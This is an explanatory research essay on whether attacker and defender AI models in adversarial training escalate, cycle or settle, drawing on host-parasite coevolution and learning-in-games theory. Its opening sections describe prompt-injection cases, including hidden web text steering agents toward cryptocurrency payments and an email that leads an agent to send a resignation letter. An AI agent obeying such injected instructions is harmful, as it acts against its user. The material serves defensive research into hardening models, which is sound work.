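# Do attack and defence among AI models escalate, cycle or settle?

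## What escalation, cycling and settling mean, and how to tell them apart

Developers train some AI models to manipulate other AI models, and they train others to resist the manipulation. Once a model has learned to ignore one sort of trick, the next manipulator has to find another, which then becomes the next thing to resist. Biologists have long studied similar contests between hosts and parasites, especially between bacteria and the viruses that infect them (phage). They call this coevolution, meaning repeated change on two sides, with each change a response to the other side's last one. In the long run such a contest may escalate, with both sides growing stronger. It may cycle, with strategies or levels of strength coming and going. Or it may settle and stop changing. Which of these happens affects whether a company that patches its model after every new attack makes lasting progress.

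OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a mild example of an attack on an AI agent, a language model that can browse, click and send messages by itself. A user asks the agent to research apartments, and one of the listings includes text telling the agent to recommend that apartment. The agent follows the instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found real websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

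Text of this kind is a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines this as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model by slipping malicious instructions into the conversation. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the indirect form; in the direct form, the user types the attack into the chat to override the developer's instructions. In a jailbreak, the user instead aims to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, for instance by presenting a question about malware as role-play.

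People write many such attacks by hand, but a model can also learn to write them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to find injections that work against its own browser agent. It used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Before settling on an attack, the model could test it on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack. One attack it found uses a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user wants only an out-of-office message, but while working on it the agent reads the malicious email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks the model had found and released it to all Atlas users.

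That is one full exchange between an attacker, the model trained to make another model misbehave, and a defender, the model trained to resist while still doing its task. The defender must still do its task because an agent could otherwise resist malicious email by refusing to read any email. Training a defender on attacks is called adversarial training. In iterated adversarial training, developers repeat this over several rounds, using a new attacker against the latest defender each time. In self-play, the attacker and defender learn at the same time by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one such system, in which the attacker earns reward for causing a valid failure and the defenders earn it for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks.

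### Three outcomes

Escalation means that both sides keep what they have learned and grow stronger overall, so later versions beat all earlier opponents. For example, the tenth attacker breaks the first nine defenders, and the tenth defender stops the first nine attackers. Biologists call this arms-race dynamics.

Cycling, which biologists call fluctuating selection, means that strategies or levels of strength rise and fall with no lasting gain. It comes in two forms. In one, attackers and defenders change what they specialise in. Suppose most defenders have learned to spot forged messages from an administrator. Attackers switch to imitating the model's own reasoning, defenders retrain against that and get worse at spotting forgeries, and forgeries work again. Each side is about as good as before, but at something different. Rare strategies have an advantage because opponents adapt to whatever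 is common.

The other form concerns range, meaning how many different opponents a single attacker can beat or a single defender can resist. Broad resistance may reduce ordinary performance. A defender that treats every instruction in a document as suspect will also ignore instructions that its user wanted it to follow. If the developer then makes it less strict, its range shrinks and old attacks start to work. Ashby and Boots (2017), in *Multi-mode fluctuating selection in host-parasite coevolution*, found both forms in one mathematical model, with quick changes of specialism among types of equal range and a slower cycle between narrow and broad range. They add that an experimenter has to sample often to see this. Cycles can also occur without specialists. Best, Ashby and colleagues (2017), in *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity*, obtained regular cycles in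 a model where one parasite is better than another against every host, provided that resistance and infectivity have drawbacks.

*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes a borderline case, a chase in which the victim keeps moving to something new and the exploiter keeps following. Old strategies need not return, so a chase need not be a cycle in the strict sense. But an exploiter that can only beat the victim's current strategy has not become stronger in general, so a chase is closer to changing specialisms than to escalation.

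Settling means that the contest stops changing, and it can do so in three quite different ways:

- **Defender victory.** No attack gets through any more, or attackers give up because success costs too much. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, judges the equivalent, a win for the bacteria, to be a frequent result in laboratory contests with phage.
- **Attacker victory.** Every defender that can still do its job falls. A parasite that wins this thoroughly may exterminate its host; a developer in the same position might withdraw the product.
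- **Stable balance.** Both sides persist and neither changes. The balance need not be even, and attacks could go on succeeding 2% of the time or 90% of the time. Nor does it require a single type on each side: Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, distinguish equilibria where one type prevails from those where several coexist in steady proportions.

These outcomes can follow one another. Best and colleagues argue that an arms race cannot go on indefinitely, because the drawbacks of further adaptation mount or bodies reach physical limits, and that coevolution must eventually end in an equilibrium or in cycling. If that carried over to AI, escalation would always be temporary, and the useful question would be how long it lasts. But the argument depends on those drawbacks and limits, and AI developers, unlike bacteria, can add computing power or start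 again from a better model.

Much of the literature describes these patterns with two metaphors, the Red Queen and the arms race. The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the Red Queen in 1973, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. He wanted to explain why groups of species that had survived longer seemed no less likely to die out, and he proposed that their enemies and competitors kept evolving too. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote the standard account of the "arms race" in 1979. Dennehy uses "Red Queen" for cycling, as the opposite of an arms race, while Brockhurst and colleagues count escalation, cycling and the chase as three modes of the Red Queen. "Red Queen dynamics" in a paper may therefore mean either escalation or cycling.

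### The time-shift test

Biologists tell the outcomes apart by testing opponents from different times against each other. They freeze samples of both sides at intervals during the contest and later thaw them to test, for example, parasites from one date against hosts from earlier, the same and later dates. Storage is easier with AI models, since a developer can save an exact copy (a checkpoint) at any point in training. Wallace and colleagues have tested attacker checkpoints against earlier and later defender checkpoints.

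The procedure has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the attacker and of the defender at the end of every round.
2. When the contest is over, run every saved attacker against every saved defender, with the same tasks and the same number of tries in each pairing.
3. Write the attack success rates into a grid, with attackers as rows and defenders as columns.
4. Hold one side fixed and follow the other through time, then swap.

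Comparing two grids requires the same definition of "attack success rate" for both. Wallace and colleagues use the phrase in one experiment for the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, and in another for the average over all attempts. The two measures can differ greatly. An attacker that succeeds on one try in five will get through at least once in 89% of cases if it has ten independent tries at each. In the invented tables below, the rate is the share of single attempts that succeed.

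The diagonal from top left to bottom right matches each attacker with its current opponent (attacker 1 against defender 1, and so on). The attacker is newer than the defender in the cells below the diagonal and older in the cells above it.

**Escalation**

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Attacker 3 | 90% | 70% | 50% |

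The figures are all over 50% below the diagonal and under 50% above it, and they move further from 50% with distance from the diagonal. Newer attackers do better against the same defender, as each column shows from top to bottom, and newer defenders do better against the same attacker, as each row shows from left to right. Averaged over the three defenders, attacker 1 succeeds 30% of the time, attacker 2 50% and attacker 3 70%, so range has grown. Escalation requires both sides to improve. If the figures fell along the rows but stayed flat down the columns, only the defender would be improving, which Dennehy would call evolution rather than coevolution.

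**Cycling**

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Attacker 3 | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The two far corners have changed. At the bottom left, attacker 3 does badly against defender 1 because it has lost the trick that worked on it. At the top right, attacker 1 beats defender 3. Each attacker still averages 50% over the three defenders, so none has gained range, and this is the changing of specialisms. If range were rising and falling, the averages would rise over some rounds and fall over others. In a chase, both far corners would be low, because attacker 3 would have lost what worked on defender 1 and defender 3 would no longer be vulnerable to attacker 1.

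A single person's immune system can also lose old resistance. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, by Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, recounts the case of a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose doctors had stored blood and virus samples over many years. Plasma from 1990 could neutralise neither the 1977 strain of the virus nor the strain circulating in the patient at the time. Plasma from a year later neutralised the 1990 strain, but still not the 1977 one. Gaining resistance to the recent strain while having none to the old one fits cycling better than escalation. It also fits a chase, since nothing in the record shows the 1977 strain coming back.

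**Settling (stable balance)**

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker 3 | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Here both sides improved once and then stopped. The rows for attackers 2 and 3 are identical, and so are the columns for defenders 2 and 3. If the defender had won, the figures would be near zero throughout the last column, and if the attacker had won, they would be near 100% throughout the bottom row.

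### Why current opponents are not enough

Every diagonal entry in all three tables is 50%. Testing only the newest attacker against the newest defender in each round would therefore produce the same flat line whether the models were getting much stronger, cycling or not changing. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that each new adaptation is offset by a counter-adaptation on the other side, so pairs from the same time may show little change even while both sides are changing fast.

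A changing diagonal is hardly more informative. Falling attack success between current opponents could mean that the defender is winning for good, that it has pulled ahead for a while in an escalation, or that its range is at the high point of a cycle. It could also reflect when the developer saves the models. The attacker looks weaker if both are saved just after the defender has trained than if they are saved just after the attacker has.

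Gandon and colleagues put the point into a formula for a simple cycling contest, in which host and parasite each have two types whose frequencies swing back and forth. For samples taken at single moments, the parasite's average success is

W(D) = 1/2 + A·A′·cos(C − B·D)

D is the time shift, positive when the parasite comes from the host's future. A and A′ are the sizes of the two swings, B sets the speed of the cycle, and C is the lag with which the parasite follows the host. Success rises and falls in a wave as D grows, whereas under escalation it only rises. The formula reproduces the cycling table above when the cycle is three rounds long, the lag is a quarter of a cycle and A·A′ is about 0.23. For current opponents D is zero, so the formula becomes 1/2 + A·A′·cos C. If the lag is a quarter of a cycle, cos C is zero, so average success is 50% whatever the size of the swings.

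The same formula shows how the full test can go wrong. Near D = 0 the wave rises just as the escalation line does, and Gandon and colleagues warn that the two cannot be told apart over short shifts. The invented tables have the same flaw, since all three are identical without the third row and third column. Sampling too sparsely is just as bad, because saved versions exactly one full cycle apart would perform against each other as if no time had passed, and the cycle would look like a settled contest.

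In a well-known study of water fleas, Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) revived dormant fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of pond mud covering about 30 years. The parasites infected fleas of their own time better than fleas from the past or the future. Gandon and colleagues interpret this as cycling in which the parasite lags its host by less than a quarter of a cycle. They also show that the result depends on the spacing of the layers, since the pattern appears when the layers are half a cycle apart but not when they are a whole cycle apart. Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015), in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, recommend testing at several time points across the period in which change is likely.

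The grid contains only saved opponents, and adding more time points does not fix this. Two identical rows at the bottom may mean that no better attack exists, but they may also mean that the attacker's training got stuck or that its developer stopped funding it. A low last column is ambiguous too, because a defender that stops every attacker in the archive can still fail against a style of attack that none of them used. To claim that a contest has settled, a developer also needs to test the defender against an attacker it has never faced, trained or recruited after the defence was finished.

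## Population genetics: when hosts and parasites race and when they cycle

A time-shift grid can show that a contest cycled, but not why. To explain why, biologists use population genetics, which tracks how common each inherited type is from one generation to the next. Its models of hosts and parasites start from a table of which parasites can infect which hosts. Most of the theory concerns two such tables, called matching alleles and gene-for-gene. Matching alleles produces cycles almost by itself, while gene-for-gene produces a race, at least as long as being effective against every opponent carries no disadvantage.

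### Matching alleles

In the matching-alleles model (an allele is one version of a gene), a parasite infects only the host type it matches. The model is based on invertebrate immune systems, which distinguish the animal's own tissue from foreign matter, so a parasite must resemble its host to avoid detection.

| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite A | infects | fails |
| Parasite B | fails | infects |

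Each parasite type infects only one host type, and each host type resists only one parasite type, so no type is stronger overall. Let h be the share of hosts that are type A and p the share of parasites that are type A. Suppose each host meets one parasite at random. A type-A parasite succeeds with probability h and a type-B parasite with probability 1 − h, so type A spreads among the parasites whenever h is above one half. A type-A host is infected with probability p and a type-B host with probability 1 − p, so type A spreads among the hosts whenever p is below one half.

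Suppose 80% of the hosts are type A and the parasites are evenly split. Type-A parasites infect four times as often as type-B parasites, so their share grows. Once type-A parasites are in the majority, type-A hosts start to decline, but type-A parasites keep gaining until those hosts fall below half. By then most parasites specialise in a host that is getting scarce. Type-B parasites then take over, and the sequence repeats with A and B swapped.

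Song, Gokhale and colleagues (2015), in *Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size*, give equations that reduce in this case to

dh/dt = s·h(1 − h)(1 − 2p)

dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)(2h − 1)

where s is the harm that infection does. Under these equations the product h(1 − h)·p(1 − p) stays constant, because h(1 − h) and p(1 − p) always change by equal and opposite percentages. The populations therefore travel round a closed loop for ever, neither settling at an even mixture nor swinging more and more widely. On a small loop the parasites run a quarter of a cycle behind the hosts, which is the lag that gave the cycling table its flat 50% diagonal. The same equations describe matching pennies, a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

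Buckingham and Ashby's review of 219 theoretical papers found that matching models readily produce fast cycles, but that these cycles may die away once population sizes can change. As resistance to a common parasite spreads, the parasite becomes rarer, so hosts gain less from resisting it. Random events can sustain cycles that would otherwise fade.

### Gene-for-gene

The gene-for-gene model comes from the study of crop diseases, particularly H. H. Flor's work on flax and the rust fungus that attacks it. In this model, some types of host resist more than others, and some types of parasite infect more than others.

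| | Susceptible host | Resistant host |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow parasite | infects | fails |
| Broad parasite | infects | infects |

Plant pathologists call the broad parasite "virulent" and the narrow one "avirulent", but here the words don't describe how ill the host becomes.

If a share r of hosts is resistant and a share v of parasites is broad, a narrow parasite succeeds with probability 1 − r and a broad one always succeeds, so broad parasites spread as long as any hosts are resistant. A resistant host is infected with probability v and a susceptible one always is, so resistance spreads as long as any parasites are narrow. Selection never favours a return to narrow parasites or susceptible hosts. This is escalation, but a single gene allows only one round of it, because resistance protects no host once every parasite is broad.

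More rounds require more genes. In the versions with several loci (positions in the genome), a host resists if it has a resistance gene at any locus where the parasite lacks the counter-gene. A new resistance gene restores protection until parasites acquire the gene that defeats it. With five loci this can happen five times, and then a parasite that infects every host has won. When generality carries no penalty, the result is therefore a race that the attacker eventually wins, unless new resistance genes keep appearing. The table itself ensures this result. *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution* (Fenton and Brockhurst, 2007) notes that three of the four pairings end in infection, so the parasite is effectively ahead from the start.

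### The cost of generality

In nature, generalist hosts and parasites often lose some ordinary performance by having a wide range. For example, some strains of barley scald, a fungal disease, infect only a few families of barley but make them very sick, while others infect many families mildly. Including this loss changes the algebra.

Suppose resistance lowers a host's fitness by c whether or not parasites are present, and breadth reduces a parasite's success on every host by a fraction k. A broad parasite then succeeds with probability 1 − k and a narrow one with probability 1 − r, so breadth is an advantage only when r is greater than k. Resistance protects only against narrow parasites, which raises a host's fitness by s(1 − v), so it is a net advantage only when s(1 − v) is greater than c, or equivalently when v is less than 1 − c/s.

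With s = 0.5, c = 0.05 and k = 0.1, selection favours broad parasites when more than 10% of hosts are resistant, and resistant hosts when fewer than 90% of parasites are broad. When nearly all parasites are broad, hosts lose their resistance. Once resistant hosts fall below 10%, narrow parasites return. When narrow parasites exceed 10%, resistance spreads again, and broad parasites then return. *Infection genetics* (Agrawal and Lively, 2002) describes the same four steps.

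The parasite's cost k sets the level around which host resistance cycles, and the host's cost c sets the level around which parasite breadth cycles. Lowering the cost of resistance therefore produces more broad parasites, not more resistant hosts. If resistance costs the host more than infection does (c greater than s), it never gives a net benefit. Song and colleagues found that resistant hosts and broad parasites then both die out, and the contest settles.

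Agrawal and Lively also built a model that ranges continuously from pure matching alleles to pure gene-for-gene. Between these extremes, broad parasites infect the additional hosts only partially. They simulated two loci for 5,000 generations and measured how much the hosts' gene frequencies varied over the last 1,000. Under pure gene-for-gene, when resistance did not reduce fitness, the resistance genes took over and gene frequencies did not cycle. When each resistance gene reduced the host's fitness by 10% and each counter-gene reduced the parasite's by 50%, the hosts' gene frequencies varied nearly as much as under matching alleles.

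Cycles also appeared without costs as soon as the model moved slightly away from pure gene-for-gene, and halfway to pure matching they were a little larger than under pure matching itself. This is hardly an exception to the rule that gene-for-gene cycles need costs, because at the halfway point the broadest parasite does only a quarter as well on the least resistant host as that host's own specialist does. Cycling depends on whether any type is the best against every opponent, and either a direct cost or imperfect breadth can prevent that.

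With many loci, costs can also stop escalation at a modest range. Sasaki (1999), in *Host-parasite coevolution in multilocus gene-for gene system*, found that when both costs are small, the number of resistance genes in hosts and counter-genes in parasites rises and falls in a long cycle. A faster cycle runs within it, as hosts with equally many resistance genes at different loci take turns being common. Ashby and Boots found the same combination in their model. If the parasite's cost passes a threshold, or if there are enough loci, the cycling stops. Each host then has one or two resistance genes, which differ from host to host, and the parasites have no counter-genes.

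Variety among the hosts keeps parasites with broader ranges from spreading, even though no single host resists a wide range of parasites. If each host has one resistance gene and these genes are spread evenly over five loci, a parasite with one counter-gene overcomes the resistance of only a fifth of the hosts, but the gene reduces its fitness in every host it enters. With ten loci, it would overcome the resistance of only a tenth.

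Fenton and Brockhurst reran Sasaki's model with differently shaped fitness penalties. When both penalties were low, repeated arms races each ended in a crash, with hosts cycling through low levels of resistance and parasites through high levels of breadth. The simple algebra gives the same result, since small c and k put the turning point at few resistant hosts and many broad parasites. When each additional counter-gene carried a larger penalty than the last, cycles continued at penalty levels that would otherwise have stopped them. Chance also affected the outcome in this case. At high penalties, some runs lost all their counter-genes early and settled, while others with identical penalties kept cycling.

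A general defence can be worth having against adaptable opponents even if it greatly reduces the defender's fitness. *Host–pathogen coevolution promotes the evolution of general, broad-spectrum resistance* compares hosts that can evolve specific resistance, general resistance or both. When the pathogen could not evolve, hosts usually kept only one kind, and kept both only if neither reduced their fitness much. Once the model included a pathogen type that could evolve in response, general resistance survived even when it reduced fitness more, and specific resistance became less common.

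### Range as a sliding scale

Models can also treat range as a continuous quantity instead of a whole number of genes. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) uses such a model to explain why the bacteria and phage in its experiments mostly escalated in rich medium and often cycled in poor medium. Hosts have a resistance range u and parasites an infection range v. A host with a larger u has fewer offspring, and a parasite with a larger v transmits less well, even to the hosts it can infect.

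Best and colleagues write out a transmission rate of this type:

β(u, v) = β₀(v) · [1 − 1/(1 + exp(κ(v − u)))]

β₀(v) is the highest rate that a parasite with range v can reach, and it falls as v grows. The bracket is close to 1 when v is far above u, one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when v is far below u. The constant κ sets how sharp the change is.

The method is adaptive dynamics, which works through one small mutation at a time. Begin with one host type and one parasite type whose numbers have stopped changing, with X healthy hosts and Y infected ones. Then add a few mutant hosts with a slightly different range u′. They grow at the rate

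a(u′) − β(u′, v)·Y − (losses to crowding and natural death)

where a(u′) is their birth rate. If the result is positive, the mutants spread and usually replace the original type. A wider range is therefore worth having as long as the births it costs are fewer than the infections it prevents, and it prevents more of them when Y is large. A mutant parasite grows at the rate β(u, v′)·X minus the death rate of infected hosts, so it gains from a wider range until the drop in β₀ outweighs the better access to resistant hosts.

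A balance point is a pair of ranges at which neither side gains from a small change. It may be unstable. If the hosts' range rises slightly above it, the parasites widen theirs in response. Resistance then protects the hosts less but is just as much of a burden, so they narrow their range, and the parasites do the same. The two ranges spiral back to the balance point if each swing is smaller than the last, and away from it if the swings grow. A small displacement behaves like e^(ρt)·cos(ωt), so the spiral turns from inward to outward when ρ passes from negative to positive. This change is a Hopf bifurcation, and in this model it is where lasting cycles in range begin.

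Lopez Pascua and colleagues gradually lowered the fitness penalty for resistance in their model. At high penalties, both sides evolved the smallest possible range. Lower penalties led to a stable intermediate range, or to narrow and broad types coexisting. Reducing the penalty further produced cycles, and at the lowest penalties both sides evolved the maximum range and stayed there. Reducing crowding among hosts, which makes populations larger, produced the same sequence. Lopez Pascua and colleagues count the last stage as an arms race, but it stops at a maximum they built into the model.

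When fitness penalties are very small, Sasaki's model still cycles but this one does not. The difference probably comes from how well resistance works against the broadest parasite. In Sasaki's gene-for-gene model, that parasite makes resistance completely useless, so hosts lose it even if the penalty is tiny. On the smooth curve, a host with the maximum range still halves the broadest parasite's transmission, so resistance with a small penalty is still worth keeping. Whether a defence with a small penalty lasts may therefore depend on whether the best attack defeats it completely or only weakens it.

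### Cycles without specificity

Many theorists expected the infection table to settle the matter. Engelstadter (2015) wrote that the genetics of infection largely determine whether cycling emerges. Best and colleagues tested this view with the model mentioned earlier, which cycles even though it has no specificity. They call it "universal", and its transmission rate is

β = H·P + m

where H is the host's susceptibility, P is the parasite's infectivity, and m is a baseline that no host can get rid of. Less susceptible hosts have fewer offspring, and more infective parasites kill their hosts sooner. They obtained the cycles with m = 0.5.

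Cycles are possible only if the baseline, m, is positive. A small increase in P raises the rate of new infections in proportion to H·X, but it shortens each infection because the host dies sooner. When numbers are steady, each infection causes exactly one more before it ends, so (H·P + m)·X equals the death rate of infected hosts. If m is zero, H·X equals that death rate divided by P, which does not depend on H. The parasite's best P is then the same whatever the hosts do, so the parasite never responds to them and there can be no cycle. If m is positive, the best P depends on H.

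Best and colleagues searched a wide range of costs and other settings in their matching model, where specificity is tightest, and found no stable cycles. They found only erratic oscillations, in which the chase between host and parasite reversed direction whenever a small mutation carried one side past the other. Tight specificity is usually associated with cycling, so this result is nearly the opposite of the usual pattern.

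The result shows only that cycles are possible. Best and colleagues first looked for costs that would produce cycles, and the cycles occur in only part of the range of conditions they explored. They also assumed many genes of small effect, unlike the few strong genes in the classic tables. Frank (1993), in *Coevolutionary genetics of plants and pathogens*, had already found that the table leaves much undecided. He concluded from a gene-for-gene model that stability depends mainly on demography, such as how fast the pathogen can multiply, and less on the costs of resistance and virulence.

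The table of who can infect whom still determines the outcome when generality carries no fitness penalty. Best and colleagues found that without a penalty, the universal and range models always evolved to their limits, and only the matching model kept changing. When there is a penalty, its size and the number of infections in circulation matter at least as much as the table.

### Predictions for experiments

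Raising the cost of a wide range of resistance or infectivity should turn a race into cycles in range, and raising it further should produce a steady state with modest ranges or none. To test this, experimenters have to measure the cost directly, for example by growing resistant hosts without parasites. Agrawal and Lively noted that a few studies had found such costs and many had not. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* reports strong specificity and no apparent cost in water fleas and their bacterial parasite. This fits the matching-alleles model, in which types can coexist without any cost. The shape of the cost curve is a less reliable guide to the outcome. Fenton and Brockhurst found more cycling when the parasite's costs accelerated, whereas Buckingham and Ashby report that accelerating costs usually favour a single stable type.

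**Encounter rate.** Resistance is more valuable to hosts that meet parasites more often. Best and colleagues expect little resistance when contact is rare, cycles when it is frequent, and a race when it is most frequent. Adding nutrients is an imperfect way to test this, because it makes bacterial populations denser but can also reduce the disadvantages of resistance. Mixing the culture more vigorously is a better test because it mainly changes how often phage meet bacteria.

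**Population size.** Larger host populations should make escalation more likely, because hosts and parasites meet more often. Very small populations should be less predictable, because a rare type can die out by chance before it becomes useful. Identical small cultures might therefore end differently, with some still cycling and others settled, so experimenters need many replicates.

**Specificity.** Cycles should be fast and irregular under tight matching, and slower and more regular where range varies. In Agrawal and Lively's simulations, the period roughly doubled between these two extremes. Distinguishing regular from irregular cycles requires records of several complete cycles.

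## Game theory: why learning opponents circle and when they converge

Game theory applies both to hosts and parasites, which change through births and deaths, and to AI models, which change through training, because its equations depend only on how well each option does against the opponent's current behaviour. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies, possibly random mixtures, from which neither side gains by changing alone. Every game with a finite list of options has at least one, but players who learn from experience may never reach it, and under several standard learning rules they circle round it instead.

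### The two-attack game

Suppose an attacker can use attack A, an email that imitates the user's employer, or attack B, a web page with hidden instructions. The defender can guard against only one at a time. The attacker earns +1 if the attack is unguarded and −1 if it is guarded, and the defender earns the opposite. This game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss.

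Let x be the share of attacks that are A, and y the share of the time that the defender guards A. Attack A then earns 1 − 2y on average, and attack B earns 2y − 1. If each side gradually shifts towards whichever option is doing better, in the way that natural selection shifts a population, the rates of change are

x' = 2x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

y' = 2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

These are the matching-alleles equations with s = 2, except that here the defender has to match the attacker, whereas a parasite has to match its host.

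As in that model, the product x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) stays constant. It is largest at the equilibrium, x = y = 1/2, and play that starts from any other mixture follows a closed loop around that point.

For example, suppose 80% of attacks are A and the defender guards against each attack half the time. The defender moves towards guarding against A, which makes A succeed less often, so the attacker moves towards B. By the time attacks are evenly split, the defender guards against A 80% of the time. Attacks then fall to 20% A, the defender moves towards guarding against B, and the same sequence repeats with A and B swapped. The attack success rate, here the share of single attempts that meet no guard, swings between 40% and 60% twice in every cycle.

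x and y both average exactly 1/2 over a lap, and half of all attacks succeed. y averages 1/2 because ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 2(1 − 2y) and returns to its starting value after each lap, so 1 − 2y must average zero. A developer who pooled results over a long period would see what looks like a stable balance.

### A defence that stops both attacks

Now give the defender a third option, a complete defence that stops both attacks but costs c in ordinary performance. It earns the defender 1 − c whatever the attacker does. Guarding A earns 2x − 1 and guarding B earns 1 − 2x, so the average of the two is always zero. Let a, b and d be the shares of the time that the defender guards A, guards B and uses the complete defence. The same learning rule gives

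d/√(ab) = K·e^((1 − c)t)

where t is time and K depends on the starting mixture.

If c is below 1, this ratio grows without limit and the complete defence replaces the others. Both attacks then fail equally, so the attacker's mixture stops changing. The share of attack A can settle anywhere between c/2 and 1 − c/2. Outside that range, guarding only against the more common attack would work better for the defender than the complete defence. With c = 0.4, the attacker could settle on using A anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time.

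If c is above 1, the ratio shrinks towards zero and the defender abandons the complete defence. The loop gets somewhat smaller as this happens, but the circling between A and B continues. If c is exactly 1, all three defences stay in use and their shares keep circling.

The threshold is 1 because stopping an attack raises the defender's score by 2 points (from −1 to +1), and a defender that guards at random already stops half of the attacks. With n possible attacks and one guard at a time, random guarding stops only one in n, so the threshold rises to 2(1 − 1/n), or 1.8 for ten attacks. A defender facing more kinds of attack can therefore give up more ordinary performance for a general defence and still benefit. In the two-attack game, a general defence that stops only a share q of both attacks helps only if c is below 2q − 1. The threshold is 0.8 for a defence that stops 90% of attacks,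 while one that stops half is no better than guarding at random, even if it doesn't reduce ordinary performance.

In the gene-for-gene model, by contrast, a small fitness penalty for resistance was enough to keep hosts and parasites cycling, because broad parasites overcome resistance completely, whereas no attack in this game gets past the complete defence.

### Circling in larger games

The loops also occur with more than two attacks and under other learning rules. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned and plays a mixture weighted towards the highest totals, with a penalty for relying on too few strategies. One choice of penalty gives the equations above, and other choices give versions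 of gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks.

They proved that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use every strategy, play almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different rules from the family. The proof uses a conserved quantity, which in the two-attack game amounts to the constant product, to show that play stays away from the edges. It also shows that a cloud of nearby starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so the cloud cannot collapse onto the equilibrium. The path closes exactly in games with two strategies, but it need not in games with many.

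Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that when no equilibrium uses every strategy, the unused ones die out and play keeps shifting among the rest. The complete defence dies out in this way when c is above 1, and the two specialised guards die out when c is below 1.

Circling is hard to detect from a player's overall record. A common measure of learning is regret, the amount by which the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have outperformed the player. Under these rules, average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, even while play cycles forever. A defender can therefore do almost as well against all past attacks as the best single defence would have, and still be about to lose to an attack it has seen before.

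### Outward spirals and inward ones

These equations assume continuous learning, but training happens in steps. A common stepwise version, multiplicative weights, multiplies the share of each strategy by e^(η·payoff), where η is the step size, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Each step follows a straight line while the path curves, so it lands slightly outside the loop. Near the equilibrium of the two-attack game, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further from equilibrium. Cutting the step size to 0.01 reduces the widening to about 3% per lap.

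*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that play moves towards the boundary in any zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, even if the players use different or gradually decreasing step sizes. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proved the same result for constant steps. At the boundary of the two-attack game, the attacker uses one attack almost exclusively for a long time, then abruptly switches to the other. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) notes that behaviour there can be highly unpredictable. Even so, *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proved that, for gradient descent in two-by-two games, average regret vanishes in the long run while play moves away from equilibrium.

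The loops widen partly because both sides update at the same time. If the defender updates only after seeing the attacker's new mixture, the same algebra shows that a small loop near the equilibrium stays the same size. Iterated adversarial training alternates like this, which might make its cycles steadier than those of self-play, but alternation alone does not make them die out.

A small change to the learning rule can make the players' strategies converge instead of circling. In the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, each player responds to twice the latest payoff minus the one before, in effect assuming that the opponent's latest change in strategy will continue. In the two-attack game with η = 0.1, a small loop then shrinks by about 27% per lap. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that under this rule the latest strategies converge to equilibrium,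 not just their averages. Their theorem requires the game to have a single equilibrium, as almost all zero-sum games do, and a small enough step size, although they could not determine how small.

Convergence of this kind can take impractically long. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, ran the optimistic rule for 1,500 steps on two versions of a two-by-two game. It converged much faster when the equilibrium was an even split than when the equilibrium had each player using one option 90% of the time and the other 10%. They proved that the speed depends on a factor of e^(−1/δ), where δ is the smallest share that any strategy has at equilibrium. Leaving other constants aside, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes convergence about 3,000 times slower. Each step makes hardly any progress when one option is almost unused, and play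 spends many steps in that region if the equilibrium is close to it.

An attack that is only occasionally worth using could therefore keep a contest moving for longer than it is practical to train. Saving earlier versions is a partial remedy, because the best defender in the archive may be better than the newest. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also showed that in two-by-two games, at least one pair of strategies reached during learning is hard to exploit. For the best pair in T steps, the sum of the most each player could gain by switching strategies falls roughly as 1/√T, whatever δ is.

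### Training against past opponents

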